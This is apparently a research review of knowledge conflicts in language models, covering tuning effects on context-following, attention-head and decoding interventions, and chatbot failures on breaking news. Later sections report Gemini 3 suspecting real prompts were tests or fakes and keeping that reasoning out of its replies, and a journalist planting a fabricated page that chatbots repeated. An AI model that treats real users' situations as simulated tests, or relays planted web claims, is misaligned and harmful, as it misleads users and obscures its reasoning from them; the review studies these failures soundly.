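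Goyal and colleagues call this pattern context-parametric inversion. During tuning on TULU, Llama 2 lost most of an early gain in following the prompt but still finished slightly above its starting point. The inversion therefore doesn't fully explain the results of Pandere and colleagues, whose tuned models followed terse statements much less than their base versions did.

Facts learned during tuning, which could compete with the test prompts, don't seem to cause the fall. About 5% of Alpaca's examples name a country or its capital, but removing them did not prevent the fall on a test of false capitals. A shortage of examples with context wasn't the cause either. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include context, but the fall persisted when Goyal and colleagues kept only those, and even when they tuned the model on SQuAD, a reading test whose passages always contain the answer word for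 word. Telling the model to answer only from the context also didn't prevent the fall.

The fall in context-following nearly disappeared when the researchers removed examples that the model could answer without the passage. To find these examples, they tested how well the model predicted each answer with the passage deleted, then dropped the 25% it predicted best. Context-following barely declined after tuning on the filtered Alpaca data, and did not decline at all after tuning on the filtered SQuAD data. This is strong evidence that examples answerable from memory cause the fall, at least in Llama 2, the model tested.

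### Why the direction reverses

Two examples from Goyal and colleagues show how this could work. One passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the other says the same of Einstein. The model can get Emmy's instrument only from the passage, but it may have memorized Einstein's.

Training pushes up the score of a correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. Suppose a base model gives "violin" a probability of 5% for Emmy and 80% for Einstein. The pushes are 0.95 and 0.20, so examples like Emmy's dominate, and the model learns to use the passage. Once it gives the right answer 98% for Emmy and 90% for Einstein, the pushes are 0.02 and 0.10. Examples like Einstein's now dominate, and if the model's memory of Einstein predicts "violin" more strongly than the passage does, paying more attention to his name raises the probability further.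 (The percentages are invented.)

Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a very small model with one layer and one attention head. Its prompt has a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The score of each possible answer is

score = attention to context × support from context + attention to subject × support from subject + attention to relation × support from relation

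They then considered a prompt whose context contradicts a memorized fact and measured

context share = p(context's answer) ÷ [p(context's answer) + p(memorized answer)]

This share rises after the first training step and falls after the second. The proof assumes that training changes only the attention, that at least half of the examples require the context, and that the step size is suitable. It therefore shows that the reversal can happen, but not when it must happen in a real model. In Llama 2, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca, but Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in answers.

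Adding examples with no context, which require only recall, shifts attention further toward the subject. Training can also make the model memorize answers that it first had to read in the passage. Emmy's example then becomes more like Einstein's, and fewer examples require the passage.

### Attempts to prevent the fall

Goyal and colleagues tried adding passages with substituted answers to the training data, as Longpre and colleagues had done with T5. When they added an amount equal to 10% of the Alpaca data, the model followed false biographies more often but did no better on Memo Trap, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%.

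Every SQuAD passage contains the right answer, so a model that had simply learned to read more carefully should not have done worse on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the altered passages discouraged factually correct answers. On TULU, where the added data amounted to only 1%, SQuAD accuracy barely changed, but results on the false biographies improved very little and the decline continued.

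Training only the weights that determine attention, to limit how many new facts the model could memorize, improved context-following on the invented events but not on the biographies or Memo Trap. It could also lower scores on standard tests. Removing the training examples that the model could answer from memory worked best, but it also lowered the standard scores and is hard to apply to datasets that don't separate the context from the question.

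### The effect of the chat template

Tuning can also affect how well a model finds information in the prompt when no memorized answer competes with it. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in irrelevant text and asked models about it. They ran 400 such tests on the base and tuned versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

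Most of the models did worse after tuning when the prompt used the chat template. The largest drop was from 100% recall in the base model to 84.7% in the tuned one. Without the template, the same tuned model scored 99.3%. Tuning left the model's ability to find the sentence largely intact, but the chat markers made the model use that ability less reliably.

As with very long prompts, a model that draws less evidence from the text would also give more memorized answers when the text conflicts with its memory, although this experiment didn't include such conflicts. Pandere and Fouilhé left the template out of their comparisons, so they would miss this effect.

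Wang and colleagues found that the template shifted attention from the user's text toward the beginning of the model's own answer. When they increased attention to the user's text in Llama-2-13B-Chat, recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. This recovered less than half of the loss, so the shift in attention is at best a partial explanation. Increasing attention to the user's text also slightly lowered accuracy on questions that required calculations from the passage.

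Like Goyal and colleagues, they suspect that the training examples are the cause. By a measure based on attention, only 10% of the instructions in one popular collection, and 18% and 23% in two others, depended heavily on the user's text. During tuning, they added a special marker to the instructions that did, then used the marker whenever they wanted the model to rely on the prompt. On SQuAD, this raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points in models with 1.1, 7 and 8 billion parameters.

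The remedy lowered scores for general conversation in some cases. With one collection, the 7-billion-parameter model's recall of the hidden sentence rose from 34% to 70%, but its conversation score fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. The conversation score improved in other cases, including all three models tuned on the collection with the largest share of context-dependent instructions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a marker learned from only a few examples may also capture the style of those examples.

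### Training with arbitrary labels

Another approach is to give the model training examples that it can't solve from memory. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models further on 22 classification datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. The model could then work out the rule only from the examples in the prompt.

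The tests used other datasets, with four examples of each class in the prompt. The table shows how many more answers followed flipped labels after symbol tuning, and how average accuracy changed on ordinary prompts and on prompts with neither instructions nor meaningful labels.

| Parameters | Gain on flipped labels | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy without instructions or meaningful labels |
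|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 26.5 points | 63.9% → 57.6% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 33.7 points | 74.3% → 75.5% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 34.0 points | 82.2% → 84.4% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

Before symbol tuning, all three model sizes mostly kept the usual labels when the prompt reversed them. Afterwards, they followed the reversed labels about as often as the original PaLM base models did, or more often, though on average they did not do significantly better than guessing. The training contained no reversed labels, so the models had learned something more general than reversing their answers.

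After symbol tuning, the smallest model became worse at ordinary prompts, perhaps because the training had weakened its knowledge of what the labels normally mean. The two larger models improved on both kinds of prompt. On prompts without instructions or meaningful labels, the symbol-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model without this training, so the training improved this ability more than a nearly eightfold increase in parameters did.

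### Training models to choose a source

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained on examples with context relied more on the information supplied and less on parametric knowledge. However, these models did worse on knowledge-heavy tasks when the prompt supplied no context.

Researchers still commonly use false passages to train models to follow documents. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds ConFiQA, a set of questions with false contexts, to its training data to counter the reliance on memory that Goyal and colleagues described. *COFFEQA* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite a passage as little as possible so that it clearly supports a false answer. Such examples reward the model for accepting a contradiction but give it no way to tell an update from an error. As with T5, this probably makes the model easier to mislead.

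The fine-tuning method in *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of techniques for using context, takes questions that a model can answer from memory and trains it to give that answer when the accompanying passage is irrelevant. It also trains the model to follow relevant passages, even false ones. The training therefore guards against a search tool that returns a page on the wrong subject, but not against one that returns a page on the right subject with a wrong answer.

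*Controllable Context Sensitivity* (2024) describes fine-tuning models on prompts where the context conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. Each prompt includes an instruction to answer from one or the other. After fine-tuning, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 answered from the instructed source 85% to 95% of the time. This training makes it easier to steer a model toward either source, but the user still has to know which one is right.

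*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) argues that a fixed degree of reliance on context can't suit sources of varying quality. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a goal called situated faithfulness, which means that a model trusts its context only when that is warranted. A false passage can look exactly like a true update, so a model can learn situated faithfulness only from examples that include something it can check, such as a source or a date.

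### Comparing sizes when the training differs

The Ministral-3 results show that differences in training can badly distort a comparison of model sizes. The table gives the share of prompts on which each version named the memorized capital, averaged over the ten frequency groups that Fouilhé and colleagues used.

| Version | 3 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 43% | 67% |
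| Instruct | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| Reasoning | 8% | 30% | 60% |

In the base models, going from 3 to 14 billion parameters raises the share of answers that give the memorized capital by 37 points. The Instruct and Reasoning versions differ by almost 80 points at 3 billion parameters. Comparing the small Reasoning model with the large Instruct model would therefore show a very large rise with size, while comparing the small Instruct model with the large Reasoning model would show a fall. The Instruct models also give the memorized capital so often that their share has little room to rise.

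In Qwen3, tuning nearly removes the size trend on capitals. The rank correlation between parameter count and memorized answers is +0.90 for the base models and +0.14 for the tuned ones. The overall correlation that Fouilhé and colleagues report, +0.53, combines 19 base models with 12 tuned ones, so it doesn't estimate the effect of size for either group alone. They found no significant trend in the effect of tuning as model size increases, but with three sizes of Ministral-3 and five matched pairs of Qwen3, they could have detected only a very regular trend.

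The same instruction data wouldn't train every model size in quite the same way, because a larger base model has memorized more facts and can answer more of the examples without reading their context. If Goyal and colleagues' explanation is right, the larger model's context-following should start to fall earlier in tuning or fall further. A developer who stopped tuning every model after the same number of steps could then mistake this difference for a fixed preference for memory. Goyal and colleagues tested only one size from each family, so the effect of size remains a prediction.

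A stronger memory might not always resist evidence more, though. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) controlled the strength of the prior instead of estimating it, and compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Contrary evidence overrode rules more easily when the model had seen them more often in training, the opposite of what earlier work had suggested. A similar experiment with models of several sizes could separate the effect of a stronger memory from that of later training.

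Answer format can also distort the comparison. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction* reports that two prompts produced answers in different formats and that its scoring method was more sensitive to one of them, so the scores couldn't be used to measure how much the models relied on the context. Base and tuned models often differ in format too, so a fair comparison requires counting answers that match neither the prompt nor the memorized answer, and scoring both models with and without the chat template.

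## Interventions on attention heads and decoding

When a model gives the memorized answer, it may not have used the prompt, or it may have used the prompt and still ranked the memorized answer higher. The output is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have changed a model's internal computation, or the rule for picking its next word, and checked whether the prompt's answer then appears. It often does, which suggests that many of the models had used the prompt. There is much less evidence on how this varies with model size.

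### What an attention head does

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and every layer adds to these lists. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives the current token and each earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and adds a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

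Because the heads' contributions add up, researchers can calculate how much each head adds directly to the logits of "Warsaw" and "London". That doesn't show what would happen without the head, since removing it may change what later layers compute. To test the head's causal role, researchers multiply its output by some number and run the model again. Multiplying by zero removes the head, a number above one amplifies it, and a negative number reverses it. If removing a head changes the answer from "London" to "Warsaw", the head was helping to produce "London" on that prompt.

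### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues searched two Pythia models and the largest GPT-2 for the attention heads responsible for their results on capitals. Using 100 prompts that a model had answered with the true capital and 100 that it had answered with the false one, they calculated each head's contribution to the difference between the two capitals' logits. Memory heads consistently favoured the true capital, and context heads favoured the one in the prompt.

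Reversing one memory head, out of 384 in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, raised the share of context-based answers from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share of memorized answers from 43% to 4%. The difference between famous and obscure countries disappeared. Shifting the model toward memorized answers was much harder, as amplifying the same head raised their share only to 50%.

A reversed head suppresses the true capital instead of just no longer promoting it, so this result doesn't show that the model was already close to answering with the prompt's false city. The change also affected the form of the answers. Of the 62,992 outputs, the number beginning with "The capital of" and the country's name rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the prompt's city. Many of the earlier outputs had named neither city and just repeated the country, so part of the gain came from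 replacing malformed answers with a copy of the prompt's sentence.

The head also seems to specialize in geography, since its weights favour place names. On a set of facts about many subjects, the same change reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They kept only the capitals that each model could name without help, then blocked the flow of information between particular words. In GPT-2 XL, information about the question reached the last token first, and the two competing answers arrived in later layers. Blocking attention to the false capital in the prompt made the true one more probable. But blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made the true capital less probable, so the model was relying partly on the false sentence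 to recall the fact.

When the prompt stated both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time. The blocking test suggests the model was now copying the true capital from the prompt instead of recalling it. Larger models may be doing something similar when they keep a memorized answer after seeing evidence on both sides.

Jin and colleagues ranked the heads using path patching. They ran the model on the normal prompt and on a version with a placeholder instead of the false capital. Then they reran the normal prompt with a single head's output taken from the placeholder version, and measured how much that head matters by the change in the gap between the two answers. They removed the heads that most opposed the answer they wanted, usually about 5% of all heads. Averaged over the eight models, this raised the share of answers that came from the context from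 50.3% to 88.8% when they wanted the context answer, and the share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7% when they wanted the memorized one.

Removing memory heads gives better evidence that the models had used the false sentence than reversing a head does, because removal doesn't itself push the model toward the prompt's answer. Removing heads chosen using questions about capitals also worked for official languages, countries and continents, but those are all geography. In a wider test on ordinary questions with retrieved passages, the gain was smaller, at 4 to 7 percentage points in three models. Jin and colleagues didn't measure how removing the heads affected the models' other abilities.

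A plain instruction sometimes worked as well as intervening on the model's internals. Telling Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters to answer from the context raised the share of answers that came from the context from 39.4% to 100%. However, telling it to ignore the context and use its memory also raised that share, to 99.6%, so the instruction evidently changed the output for some reason other than its meaning.

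### Heads that do both jobs

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that sorting heads into two kinds breaks down when the form of the evidence changes. They removed heads from a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters and compared its answers after a terse false statement and after a coherent passage. Removing any of the four most influential heads made the context's answer more probable after the terse statement, by 11 to 18 percentage points. After the coherent passage, removing two of those heads made it less probable, by 13 and 17 points. (The paper calls all four context heads, but by Jin's definition a head whose removal favours the context is a memory head. The switch occurs under either name.)

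Removing too many heads could also reduce the benefit. After a coherent false passage, the memorized answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, so a head that had raised the probability of one answer may start to raise the probability of the other.

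Li and colleagues also analysed a simplified model with two layers, and showed that ordinary training can teach one head both to recall facts and to copy from the prompt. In a conflict, the memorized answer wins if

exp(attention to the subject) × strength of the stored fact > exp(attention to the copied word) × strength of copying

where exp is the exponential function. Each side is a product, so a stronger stored fact can lose if the head pays more attention to the word it could copy.

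The method runs the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few attention heads that had the same direction of effect in every form of conflict. The second run adds scaled copies of those outputs. Because the outputs are recorded beforehand, changing one head does not distort the measurements used to change the next. Without the intervention, Gemma answered 78.1% of questions correctly when the prompt contained no conflict and 0.2% after a coherent false passage. The intervention raised its accuracy after the false passage to 73.4%. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 83.0%.

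These figures are averages over six kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and books' authors, although Li and colleagues chose the heads using only facts about capitals. The intervention can't have supplied an author's name, so the name must have come from the model's weights, which still stored it even when the model followed the false passage.

### The same heads before and after tuning

Pandere and colleagues compared the heads in their three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, all with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They ranked heads by how strongly a small change in each one's output would shift the balance between the two answers. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of heads on both divided by the number on at least one, so two top-ten lists that share eight heads have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. The overlap between the base and tuned models' lists, averaged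 over memory heads and context heads, was 0.60 in Qwen, 0.74 in Llama and 0.82 in Gemma. Random lists would almost never overlap by more than about 0.05. The top-ranked heads were mostly in the later half of the network in both versions.

They then silenced the top five context heads by replacing their outputs with an average. The table shows the change in context-following on terse prompts. The last two columns show the drop divided by the model's original rate.

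| Family | Drop, base | Drop, tuned | Share of original rate, base | Share of original rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 points | 10 points | 46% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41 points | 12 points | 64% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83 points | 34 points | 95% | 92% |

Silencing five random heads from the same layers changed the rate by at most 3 points on average, so the effect is specific to these heads. The tuned models rarely followed a terse statement to begin with, so their drops were much smaller in percentage points. As a share of the original rate, the heads mattered almost as much after tuning as before. This supports the conclusion that tuning mainly adjusts the strength of existing heads instead of building new ones. The connections between heads changed more, with overlaps of 0.39 to 0.61.

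Silencing five memory heads raised context-following by only 4 to 25 points. Yu and colleagues found the opposite imbalance, with a memory head having far more effect than a context head. They reversed the memory head instead of silencing it, which is a much stronger intervention, and they used different models and mostly different facts.

### Counting the evidence twice

Changing how a program picks the next token requires no search for heads. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model once with the context and once without it. The program then scores every possible next token by

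adjusted score = (1 + a) × logit with context − a × logit without context

and turns these scores into probabilities in the usual way. The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Shi and colleagues used a = 1 for knowledge conflicts.

Take the Memo Trap prompt that asks for a quote ending in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The instruction is the context here, and the run without it sees only the opening of the proverb. With invented logits, and considering only two words:

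| | "fonder" | "heavy" | Probability of "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| With the instruction | 7 | 5 | 12% |
| Adjusted, a = 0.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 62% |
| Adjusted, a = 1 | 6 | 9 | 95% |

For a = 1, the score of "fonder" is 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, and the score of "heavy" is 2 × 5 − 1 = 9. The instruction alone had reduced the lead of "fonder" from 7 to 2, which was not enough to change the answer. The adjustment amplifies that shift enough to give "heavy" the higher score.

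In terms of prior and evidence, the prior log odds of "fonder" are 7, and the instruction supplies evidence of 5 for "heavy". A little algebra turns the adjusted score into

log odds of the context's answer = (1 + a) × evidence − prior

so with a = 1 the result is 2 × 5 − 7 = 3. People often describe the method as subtracting the prior, but between two words its effect is to count the evidence more than once. If the instruction had no effect on the logits, the evidence would be zero, and no value of a could produce "heavy". When the method does restore the instructed answer, the prompt must therefore have moved the model toward it, and the prior had outweighed that movement.

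Shi and colleagues let the models write freely and counted only exact matches with the expected answer as correct. The table gives the percentage correct under normal decoding and under context-aware decoding with a = 1. The substituted questions use Longpre's altered passages from Natural Questions.

| Model | Parameters | Memo Trap | Substituted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 13 billion | 32.5 → 44.5 | 18.8 → 36.9 |
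| OPT | 30 billion | 28.4 → 41.0 | 14.7 → 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 22.5 → 47.3 | 19.1 → 41.2 |
| GPT-Neo | 20 billion | 37.1 → 57.3 | 16.1 → 36.8 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 23.8 → 57.1 | 11.7 → 36.7 |
| LLaMA | 30 billion | 25.8 → 50.6 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 | 3 billion | 69.2 → 72.2 | 71.4 → 73.3 |
| FLAN-T5 | 11 billion | 82.0 → 88.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 |

Every model improved on both tests, which is fairly strong evidence that the models had been partly using the prompt but giving more weight to their prior knowledge. FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned family, had the least room to improve.

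Shi and colleagues report that the gain grew with size across seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and suggest that larger models may rely more on their priors. The table gives that idea little support, since the larger model gained more in only four of the eight comparisons. On substituted questions, the gain fell from 18.1 points for the smaller OPT model to 14.3 for the larger one.

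Even a steady rise in the gain with model size would be ambiguous. With a = 1 and only two possible answers, the method doubles the weight of the evidence, so it changes the outcome only when the evidence is weaker than the prior but stronger than half of it. A larger model can enter that range because its prior has grown stronger than the evidence, or because it now draws enough evidence from the prompt to exceed half the prior. In the second case, the larger gain would be a sign of better reading.

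### Where a restored answer can mislead

When context-aware decoding restores an answer, the prompt must have raised that answer's probability, but the model may only have been copying. The Memo Trap instruction contains the word "heavy", and context-aware decoding would amplify a tendency to repeat recent words as readily as real use of the instruction. Asking for a quote that does not end in "heavy" would help to distinguish copying from use of the instruction, as the negated statements about capitals did for Pythia.

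A large value of a creates a similar problem, because it can change the answer even when the prompt had almost no influence. For example, if the evidence is 0.1 and the prior is 7, a = 70 is enough. Success at a = 1 is more informative because it requires evidence at least half as strong as the prior.

The run without the context also measures more than memory. In Memo Trap, its prompt still contains the first words of the proverb, so part of the measured prior comes from that cue. For questions with passages, removing the passage can also change the form of the answer. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA's accuracy by about 10 points on unaltered passages, where false memories are mostly not the problem. Whatever caused that gain probably also explains some of the 25- to 28-point gains on substituted questions.

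Weakening the memorized answer doesn't always lead the model to give the prompt's answer. Jin and colleagues applied context-aware decoding to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model when the prompt contained a passage supporting a false capital. Memorized answers fell from 74.8% to 22.0%, but answers from the passage rose only from 25.2% to 27.6%. About half the outputs named neither city. For most of these questions, there is no sign that the passage's answer had ranked second.

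Li and colleagues found that the method also failed on the history-of-science questions in Memo Trap, lowering Gemma's accuracy from 29.9% to 16.9%. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) is a more recent attempt to keep the method from making outputs worse.

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters without changing its output. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations. Around the 14th layer, a probe distinguished passages that contradicted the model's memorized answer from those that supported it with about 90% accuracy. Probes that predicted whether the model would use the passage or its memorized answer performed best slightly later, around the 16th layer.

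This fits the idea that the model represents a conflict before resolving it. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The main results also come from passages with substituted names, so the probe may have detected odd text rather than a contradiction with what the model had memorized.

### How little is known about size

None of these studies compares attention heads across a wide range of model sizes within one family. Pandere and colleagues tested no models above 4 billion parameters and call larger models an open question. Li and colleagues tested models only up to 8 billion. Shi and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes but studied only decoding, and decoding results can't show whether memory heads strengthen faster than context heads as models grow.

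Jin and colleagues come closest, with three pairs of models from the same families. The table shows the share of prompts where each model gave the false capital from the context.

| Model | Unmodified | Memory heads removed | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 59.5% | 97.0% | 86.5% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 59.8% | 97.8% | 72.2% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 46.6% | 81.7% | 55.1% |
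| Pythia, 12 billion | 40.3% | 76.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 53.7% | 97.4% | 95.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 39.4% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

The larger Llama 2 model followed the context 14 points less often than the smaller one, and removing memory heads cut the difference to 5 points. We would expect this if the larger model used the false sentence nearly as well as the smaller one but had a stronger prior. The larger Pythia model also followed the context less often, but removing memory heads left the difference almost unchanged, at about 6 points.

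The two models in each pair differ in size by a factor of about two, and each answered a different set of questions with a different number of heads removed. Those differences in questions and heads removed could easily produce a gap of a few points. A proper test would remove heads from models in one family that span a much wider range of sizes, using only facts that every model knows.

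## Reports from chatbots in public use

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported the capture for the Associated Press by 8:35 that morning, Eastern time. When Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it, ChatGPT and Perplexity said it hadn't happened. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

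Marcus (2026) reprints the two wrong answers in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT blamed the user's "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity said that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

### Four causes of an outdated answer

A public chatbot is more than a language model. The company that runs it usually adds a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message that may include the date. It often adds a search tool too, which fetches web pages and puts them in the prompt. An outdated answer can therefore have at least four causes:

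- The chatbot ran no search.
- It ran a search that returned nothing useful.
- The search returned the right information, but the model rejected it.
- The user stated the new fact, but the model disbelieved the user.

A missing or fruitless search is not in itself a knowledge conflict, because it puts nothing in the prompt that contradicts the model's memory.

One answer can have two of these causes. Perplexity's objection to the premise suggests that Barrett's question assumed the capture had happened, so both chatbots rejected what the user told them. Marcus also blames ChatGPT's answer on the underlying model's inability to look up the news by itself, which suggests that ChatGPT didn't search. Perplexity is built around search, so its reference to "late 2025" may mean that it found only old pages.

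The chatbots had some reason to doubt the question, because people often ask about events that never took place. Some viral pictures of the capture were also fake, although the capture was real. In EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026), fact-checkers used a watermark detector to show that these pictures came from Google's AI tools. But the chatbots were wrong to deny the event so confidently, because a model whose training ended in 2025 has no information about January 2026. They could have answered that they didn't know.

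Marcus argues that language models without added tools are inevitably stuck at the time of their training. That is true of their weights, but it doesn't explain why two chatbots failed and two succeeded on the same news. The results more likely depended on whether and how each chatbot searched.

### A newspaper passage that ChatGPT called wrong

The philosopher Brian Earp recorded a much clearer knowledge conflict three days later. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had received the prize, which she won in 2025. ChatGPT replied that she had not received it and that he was probably thinking of the Sakharov Prize, a European Parliament award she shared in 2024.

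Earp then pasted in a sentence from that week's *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel Prize. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong", suggested that the newspaper had confused the two prizes, and recommended a correction. The right answer was in the prompt, so it doesn't matter whether ChatGPT had also run a search.

In the controlled tests, recent models were less likely to adopt an answer from the prompt once they had answered from memory, and ChatGPT had already denied the prize when Earp pasted the passage. The Sakharov Prize may have made the error harder to correct, because ChatGPT had memorized a true fact about it that seemed to explain how both Earp and the newspaper could be mistaken.

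Anyone can type a false sentence and attribute it to the *New York Times*, so ChatGPT's reply could reasonably have questioned whether the quotation was genuine. But that didn't justify telling a newspaper to correct a report about events after the model's training.

### Is 2027 next year?

In early January 2026, a user of X typed "is it 2027 next year" into Google. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Throws Shade on Google's Gemini* (2026), the AI Overview, a summary above Google's search results, answered that 2026 was next year and 2027 the year after. The question didn't give the current year, so it had to come from the system prompt, the search results or the model's memory. The answer would have been right in 2025, as we would expect if the year came from memory or an old page.

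Later answers to nearly the same question had a different fault. Futurism (2026) found that the AI Overview now gave the current year correctly as 2026 but put 2027 two years away. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both first answered "No" and then corrected the answer. Claude's wrong answer included the exact date, 15 January 2026, which must have come from the prompt or a tool because the model can't have learned the current date in training.

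These two chatbots had the right year but still began with the wrong answer. Most of their training text dates from before 2026, when "no" was correct, so the first word may have come from memory. The models may instead have answered before doing the subtraction. Asking "Is 2026 next year?" would help distinguish these explanations. A model relying on memorized text from 2025 should tend to answer "yes", whereas answering before doing the subtraction wouldn't particularly favor "yes".

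Gemini 3 answered Futurism's question correctly, although headline writers had blamed "Gemini" for the AI Overview's mistake. A company's products can run different models with different instructions, so a failure in one is weak evidence about another.

### Gemini 3 and the current date

Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, also got the date wrong. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review, reproduces an account by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access. When he told the model that the year was 2025, it replied that he was trying to trick it. He gave it articles and images as proof, but it answered that they were AI-generated fakes and pointed to supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries.

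Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he switched it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he was right. The exchange before the search was still a knowledge conflict, because he had already supplied plenty of evidence. Trusting the search tool over the user may be sensible, since a user can paste in anything.

Karpathy, however, thought he might have had an earlier version with a "stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date, the conflict was between two parts of the model's context, as it was for the models given a calendar entry and an outdated note. The model's memory of the world before 2025 could have reinforced the old date, but we can't tell from the account by how much.

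The review's other main example avoids this problem. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her work, and the system prompt gave the correct date of 18 November 2025. In the summary of its reasoning that Google displays, the model treated the date and the newsletter as fiction and GPT-5 as possibly nonexistent. It then returned the edits she had asked for, with no sign of this reasoning.

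The problem persisted into 2026. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who led the Department of War, the new name for the US Department of Defense. The model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had called the news pages it found "alternate reality or satire". In its reasoning on another question, it called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and cited the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after using a lot of time and tokens on these scenarios.

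In these cases, Gemini seems to have treated an update as a stipulation. It used the prompt's date and news as if someone had asked it to suppose them, without accepting them as true. A test that counts only final answers would record this as following the context. (The displayed reasoning is a summary, and it may not be a complete account of how the model reached its answer.)

Gemini 2.5, an older model, had made a similar mistake. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user reports that in its reasoning the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on his computer. When he questioned this, it apologized and then described April 2025 as about a year away.

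Nobody outside Google has established the cause. Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini 3 on so many tests that the model now treats ordinary requests as tests. A reader of the 2026 post wondered whether the doubt was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection. Both explanations are plausible. Either kind of training would make the model doubt its prompt in general, which is different from having a strong memory of a particular fact.

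Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns developers that if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional, the model "may revert to its training data". It recommends telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth. The guide's sample wording also tells the model to treat anything missing from the context as "completely untruthful". That instruction suits a hypothetical exercise but would be dangerous for a chatbot that reads unvetted web pages.

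### The invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily chatbots can make the opposite mistake. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had heard people could change what AI tools tell others by publishing a page on their own website. So he wrote an article for his personal site, which gets little traffic, naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and citing a South Dakota championship he had invented.

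Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes a man who spent 20 minutes writing an article that falsely claimed he was a hot dog eating champion. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim. Claude did not repeat it, but that alone doesn't show whether it found the page and rejected it or never found it.

The hoax worked partly because it had no competing answers. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this topic. The models presumably had no memorized answer either, so even a single poor source could determine their response. They failed to judge the source, but it hardly conflicted with their memorized knowledge.

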